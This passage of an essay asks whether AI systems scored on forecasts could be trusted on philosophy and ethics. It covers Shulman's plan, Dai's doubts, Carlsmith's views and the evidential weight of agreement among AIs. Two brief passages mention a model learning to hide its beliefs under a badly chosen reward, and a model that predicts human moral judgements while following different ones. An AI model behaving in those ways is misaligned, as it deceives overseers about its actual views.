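People would apply the rules to abstract questions only after these tests. Shulman expects this to work better than the way people now think about such questions, "probably quite dramatically so". To be more confident in the rules, he would check whether they also work on very hard questions where there was little evidence, as in the quantum mechanics test described earlier. But his examples are from science and technology, so success on them would not show whether the rules work in philosophy.

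### A competition between ways of reasoning

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this "the Carl plan" and describes a more ambitious version. The competing AIs would have different "epistemic constitutions", or general policies for forming beliefs. For example, one might rely on intuitions about particular cases and another on general principles. They might also differ in how much they favor simplicity over fit to the data, and in how they generalize from observable matters to unobservable ones. The AIs would compete on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would then ask the winners about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several winners to limit the influence of any one constitution's quirks.

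Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, by this plan or another, and thinks it likely that AIs would at least get closer than people do. Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges the plan's main weakness, which is that good reasoning about checkable matters may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while good reasoning in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

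Shulman's list of rules includes writing down hypotheses in advance, which is a rule that scientists can test and that favours no particular moral theory. A rule in the constitution about how much weight moral intuitions deserve is different, because it takes a side on a question that philosophers dispute.

### Two rule sets that tie

Suppose a health service can either cure one patient who is ill now or pay for prevention that will save two people whom nobody can identify in advance. It should choose prevention under the principle that every life counts equally, but the cure under a rival principle that a patient who is already ill counts three times as much.

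Two AI systems follow the same rules about matters of fact. Both start by giving the equal-lives principle an 80% chance of being right, because it is simpler, and the patient-first principle 20%. Both know that most people feel the service should help the patient in front of it. They differ only in how they interpret that feeling.

The first system's rules treat moral intuitions as strong evidence. It judges that people would be 16 times as likely to have this feeling if the patient-first principle were right, which raises the chance of that principle from 20% to 80%. The second system's rules treat them as weak evidence, because evolution might have given people the same feeling whichever principle was right. It judges that people would be only 1.5 times as likely to have the feeling if the patient-first principle were right, which raises the chance from 20% to 27%.

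| | Trusts moral intuitions | Distrusts moral intuitions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the Alzheimer's drug succeeds in its trial | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score on 10,000 resolved questions | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance that a patient who is already ill counts for more | 80% | 27% |
| Recommendation | Cure | Prevention |

The weight each system gives to moral intuitions doesn't affect its forecasts, so the two systems get the same Brier score on every question, and asking more questions could not distinguish them.

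Developers could try to avoid the tie by requiring one weight for every kind of intuition, including hunches about elections and drug trials. Some weights would then fit the outcomes better than others. But this assumes that a moral intuition deserves as much trust as a hunch about an election. Thousands of outcomes may have shaped an experienced forecaster's hunches, while no outcome has ever corrected an intuition about whose life counts more. Shulman prefers small rule sets, which would favour the single weight because one rule is shorter than two. Developers who chose it for that reason would be settling the moral question by a preference for brevity and using the forecasts only to set the size of the weight.

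The same thing happens outside ethics. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that a player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take an open box containing $1,000. Players who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer than those who take both. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* complains about someone who accepted this and still argued for taking both boxes, which is a common position among philosophers. They reason that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Both sides would forecast the same winnings for each player, but they disagree about which choice is rational.

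### Why good judgement might still carry over

Ties like these show that forecasts can't settle every dispute about method, but a good forecaster may still be better at philosophy than a bad one. People seem to use the same faculties for both. They notice when an argument proves too much, look for counterexamples, and ask what someone on the other side would say. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution never selected people for true philosophical beliefs, yet general intelligence has let them find some. Developers who aim directly at philosophical skill might therefore do better than evolution did.

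Bentham's Bulldog adds that people already know many things that nobody can check, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. A reader of the essay replied that this belief rests on observation. Physicists have a well-tested theory in which nothing special happens to a star at that boundary, which is just the limit of what can reach us. The reply partly supports the proposal, because it shows how checkable evidence can justify an uncheckable belief. But it works because one tested theory covers the stars on both sides of the boundary, and nobody has a comparable theory that covers both drug trials and the value of a life.

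Transfer is more likely if the philosopher Timothy Williamson is right about how philosophy works. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, it has no fundamentally different method and advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than a series of great visions. If so, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small parts of a problem. Its author doubts that Williamson is right, though not confidently.

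Philosophers already use some ideas from betting. One is the idea behind the consistency checks described earlier, that a trader could profit from contradictory probabilities. Philosophers use it to argue about what makes any set of beliefs rational.

The more practical case for transfer is that many disputes about values contain claims about facts. Shulman gives the example of people who opposed letting women into a profession by claiming that women did not want to enter it. If that had been true, the ban would have been unnecessary. Opponents of such reforms also predicted that society would get worse, and predictions of that kind can be checked against what happens.

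Two officials might disagree about whether to fund prevention or cures. One thinks prevention would save two people for what it costs to cure one, and the other thinks it would save one person for what it costs to cure two. A good forecast might then convince both that the first estimate is about right. If the second official now supports prevention, their dispute was never about how to value lives. If the second official still prefers cures, they at least know that they disagree about values. An AI system with a good forecasting record could be very useful in such disputes without any special insight into ethics.

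Shulman suggests a similar way to catch misleading arguments. A newspaper article can contain only true statements and still leave readers with a false belief about, say, wheat production in Iowa. An experimenter can look up the official figure and measure how many readers the article misled. The same test would work on an AI system's essay that makes a moral argument about health spending. If the essay leaves readers with less accurate beliefs about survival rates, they have reason to distrust its moral argument as well.

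Shulman also notes that better reasoning helped to undermine the divine right of kings, and that people have generally liked the changes in values that followed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge past changes by the values they now hold, so they would probably approve of the changes whether or not they were improvements.

### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies, has long argued that AI may make philosophical mistakes that nobody notices. In June 2023, Dai and Shulman discussed an early form of the plan online. Shulman expected AI to greatly reduce the cost of the self-correcting processes of science and prediction markets, and to extend them to every kind of question, including philosophical ones. He thought these processes, with cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting, would bring people's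 beliefs much closer together.

Dai replied that people understand the method of science much better than the method of philosophy, and that the two look different on the surface. It therefore "seems suspicious that the same AI-based methods happen to work equally well" for both, as quoted in the Williamson post. A commenter on that post added that philosophy has nothing like formal logic in mathematics or Solomonoff induction in science, though both of those are imperfect. Solomonoff induction is an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the ones with shorter programs.

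Developers may not need a theory of a skill to train it if outcomes show them which attempts are better. Chandak and colleagues used outcomes in this way to improve a model's forecasts without a theory of good judgement. In philosophy, developers have neither a theory of the skill nor outcomes to train on.

Dai also argued that people who are good at science are often not good at philosophy. Another participant had suggested that intelligence and careful thinking make people good at both, and offered Dai, who is good at both, as an example. Dai answered that cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful to survive in their field, yet most of them are not especially good philosophers. Dai suspected that philosophy also requires good philosophical intuitions, but could not say much about what these are.

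This observation is suggestive but hard to weigh. Nobody has a test for who is good at philosophy, so Dai relied on personal judgement, and counted a lack of interest in the subject as a philosophical mistake. Comparing only experts also makes any link between careful thinking and philosophical ability look weaker. Height helps in basketball, but it may predict little about who is best within a professional team, because everyone on the team is tall. Similarly, careful thinking might matter a great deal for philosophy without explaining differences among cryptographers, who are all careful.

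Dai's essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why philosophy might be hard for a machine to learn. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it works. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that displays an answer and may revise it later. It eventually settles on the right answer but gives no sign that it has finished. For example, many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in a three-page paper. Just before the paper appeared, an observer would have had no sign that a change was coming. A forecasting question, by contrast, has a set date on which it is resolved.

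The essay divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and gradually changing how one does both as one learns. Dai thinks machine learning might capture evaluation fairly well, but there are too few examples of important new ideas to learn from, and nobody can observe the changes inside a philosopher's head. Forecasting training also mostly exercises evaluation. A model in 1962 might weigh every published argument about knowledge with excellent judgement and still not think of Gettier's counterexamples.

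Some readers of Bentham's Bulldog's essay shared Dai's general worry but suggested improvements. One argued that if philosophy differs from checkable subjects in known ways, developers should adjust for those differences instead of just extrapolating from test scores. A reply proposed also testing the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The first reader thought this would help but not be enough, because people can also ask whether the norms an AI follows are plausible in themselves. Calling some philosophical answers "right" in a test also obscures how people decided they were right.

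Bentham's Bulldog has another plan that doesn't use forecasts. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, developers would train better AIs on those grades, and those AIs would grade the next generation. This requires graders to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and one reader said it was not at all obvious that they could. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for a Forethought podcast, also doubted that the chain would work as well as it needs to. The first grades would come from human approval, so the plan brings back the problem that forecasts were supposed to solve.

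### What is there to get right?

How much outcomes can help in ethics depends partly on what makes a moral claim true, if anything does. On some views, an act is wrong if people would condemn it after fully informed reflection. Bentham's Bulldog says this would make ethics easier for AI, because one can check what people would care about in a given situation.

Experimenters could check part of it by recruiting 600 people, asking whether a health service should choose the cure or prevention, and giving a random half several weeks of evidence and discussion. If 45% of the whole group favoured prevention at first and 60% of those who deliberated favoured it at the end, a model that forecast 58% would have done well. Developers could collect thousands of such forecasts on different moral questions and learn which models best predict how reflection changes people's minds.

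Several weeks of discussion is still far from full reflection. No experiment reaches that point, so a forecast of what people would conclude there could never be checked. A chain of forecasts about longer and longer discussions would have the same problem, because it would have no final outcome to check against. The results may also depend on details of the procedure. If one group hears the arguments for prevention first and ends at 70%, while another hears them last and ends at 50%, somebody has to decide which procedure counts as proper reflection, which is a further question about values that the experiment cannot answer.

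More time to think may not bring people closer to good values. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that people have deeper problems than a lack of time, and that they can't safely serve as the standard for powerful AI. If people's reflection is flawed, a model that accurately predicted its result would reproduce the flaws.

On a second group of views, moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Unnecessary suffering would be bad even if everyone approved of it, however much they had thought about it. Unless the truth somehow influences what people believe, every poll, experiment and historical event could turn out the same whichever moral theory was true. Forecasts of what people would believe on reflection would be useful only to the extent that reflection leads people to the truth, and no outcome can show how far it does. According to Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog leans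 towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, but expects the two to agree in the end.

Developers also can't look up which family of views is correct. As Bentham's Bulldog observes, nobody can check the claim that moral facts depend on attitudes.

There may also be no single right answer, a possibility that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, takes seriously. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when people ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People compare their judgements about cases with general principles and revise both until they fit. There may be many consistent ways to do this, and people could still care about having it done their way, even if they can't say exactly what that is.

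Carlsmith calls this "human-like philosophy" and says an AI needs both the capability to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability, because it will understand how people think, and he regards disposition as the main challenge. Forecasting scores do little to produce that disposition, because they reward any reasoning that predicts events. A model could learn to predict human moral judgements perfectly while following quite different ones itself.

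Even so, Carlsmith thinks philosophy draws on skills from other fields, including the calibration and humility of good forecasters. He also distinguishes it from other subjects that are hard to evaluate. People can't yet check a prediction about the distant future, but they can grade similar predictions about the nearer future. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, they never get that kind of feedback. They can see a consensus form, but that doesn't show the consensus is right.

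### Forecasting what philosophers will think

Developers might be tempted to use the consensus anyway, because forecasts about it can be checked. They could ask an AI what share of philosophers will accept functionalism in a 2035 survey, then score its answer against the result. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, so a computer could in principle have them.

Opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the truth. A post on Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, complains that theories keep returning after philosophers have supposedly refuted them. It claims that functionalism was a "dead letter" until excitement about AI revived it. A functionalist could reply that capable AI gave philosophers new reasons to take the theory seriously. A model could forecast the survey very well without deciding which explanation is right, by tracking which subjects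 attract funding and jobs and which views excite graduate students.

Even knowing for certain what philosophers will come to believe would be only weak evidence of whether a theory is true. Suppose there is a 70% chance that most philosophers will accept functionalism by 2035 if it is true, and a 50% chance if it is false, because fashion might favour it either way. Someone who now gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and learns that most philosophers will accept it, should raise that to only 58%. An honest model that thinks functionalism is probably false but will become popular should forecast a high share in the survey and still say that the theory is probably false. If developers rewarded the model for also giving the survey result as its answer to whether functionalism is true, they would be teaching it to hide what it believes.

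Philosophers may also soon form their views with help from AI. If most of them consult the same few systems, a forecast that philosophers will come to agree on functionalism could help make itself come true.

### When separately trained AIs agree

If no outcome can test a philosophical answer, agreement might seem the next best evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training AIs with different constitutions and trusting them more where they agree. Shulman similarly argues that members of the public who can't assess the evidence for dinosaurs can still notice that truth-seeking investigators all over the world report the same thing. He thinks honest AI systems could provide the same signal on many more subjects.

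How strongly agreement among AIs suggests that they are right depends on how they came to agree. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all five simply took their answer from the same body of writing, which is also right 70% of the time. The chance that all five agree on the right answer is

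0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ = 0.434

and the chance that they all agree on the wrong one is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 0.151

The probability that an agreed answer is right is therefore 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.151), or about 74%, hardly better than asking one AI. Adding more AIs makes agreement less informative. A thousand independent AIs would almost never be unanimous, so if a thousand agree, they almost certainly copied. The probability then falls back to 70%.

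Current AI systems could share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and because human raters with similar tastes reward their answers. If raters mark down moral conclusions that sound strange, every system will learn to avoid them, including any that are correct. The Forethought podcast raises the possibility that selecting against "weird" answers would lock in something mediocre. Giving different constitutions to copies of one model would not remove errors the model had already learned.

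A reader made a similar proposal in the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, compare them with one another and with careful human reasoning, and gain confidence if they kept agreeing. The reply was that all the models might fail on a class of philosophical problems that people had not yet discovered, so nobody would think to test them on it.

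Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two constitutions do equally well on forecasts but lead to different recommendations for the health service, people know that the answer depends on a choice that has not been tested against outcomes. They can then argue about that choice instead of trusting whichever system they happened to ask.

Agreement between AIs would also be stronger evidence if it went against the writing they all learned from. If most of that writing favours one answer, and five AIs all reject it for reasons that people can follow, they are less likely to be copying. Developers could also vary the training data, for example by training one model without any academic moral philosophy and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusions as the others.

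Before relying on agreement among AIs in ethics, developers could measure how often such agreement is misleading in science. They would need questions on which most experts were wrong and the correction came after the AIs' knowledge cutoffs. If separately trained AIs all repeated the experts' mistakes, their agreement about the value of a life would deserve little more weight than one AI's opinion.
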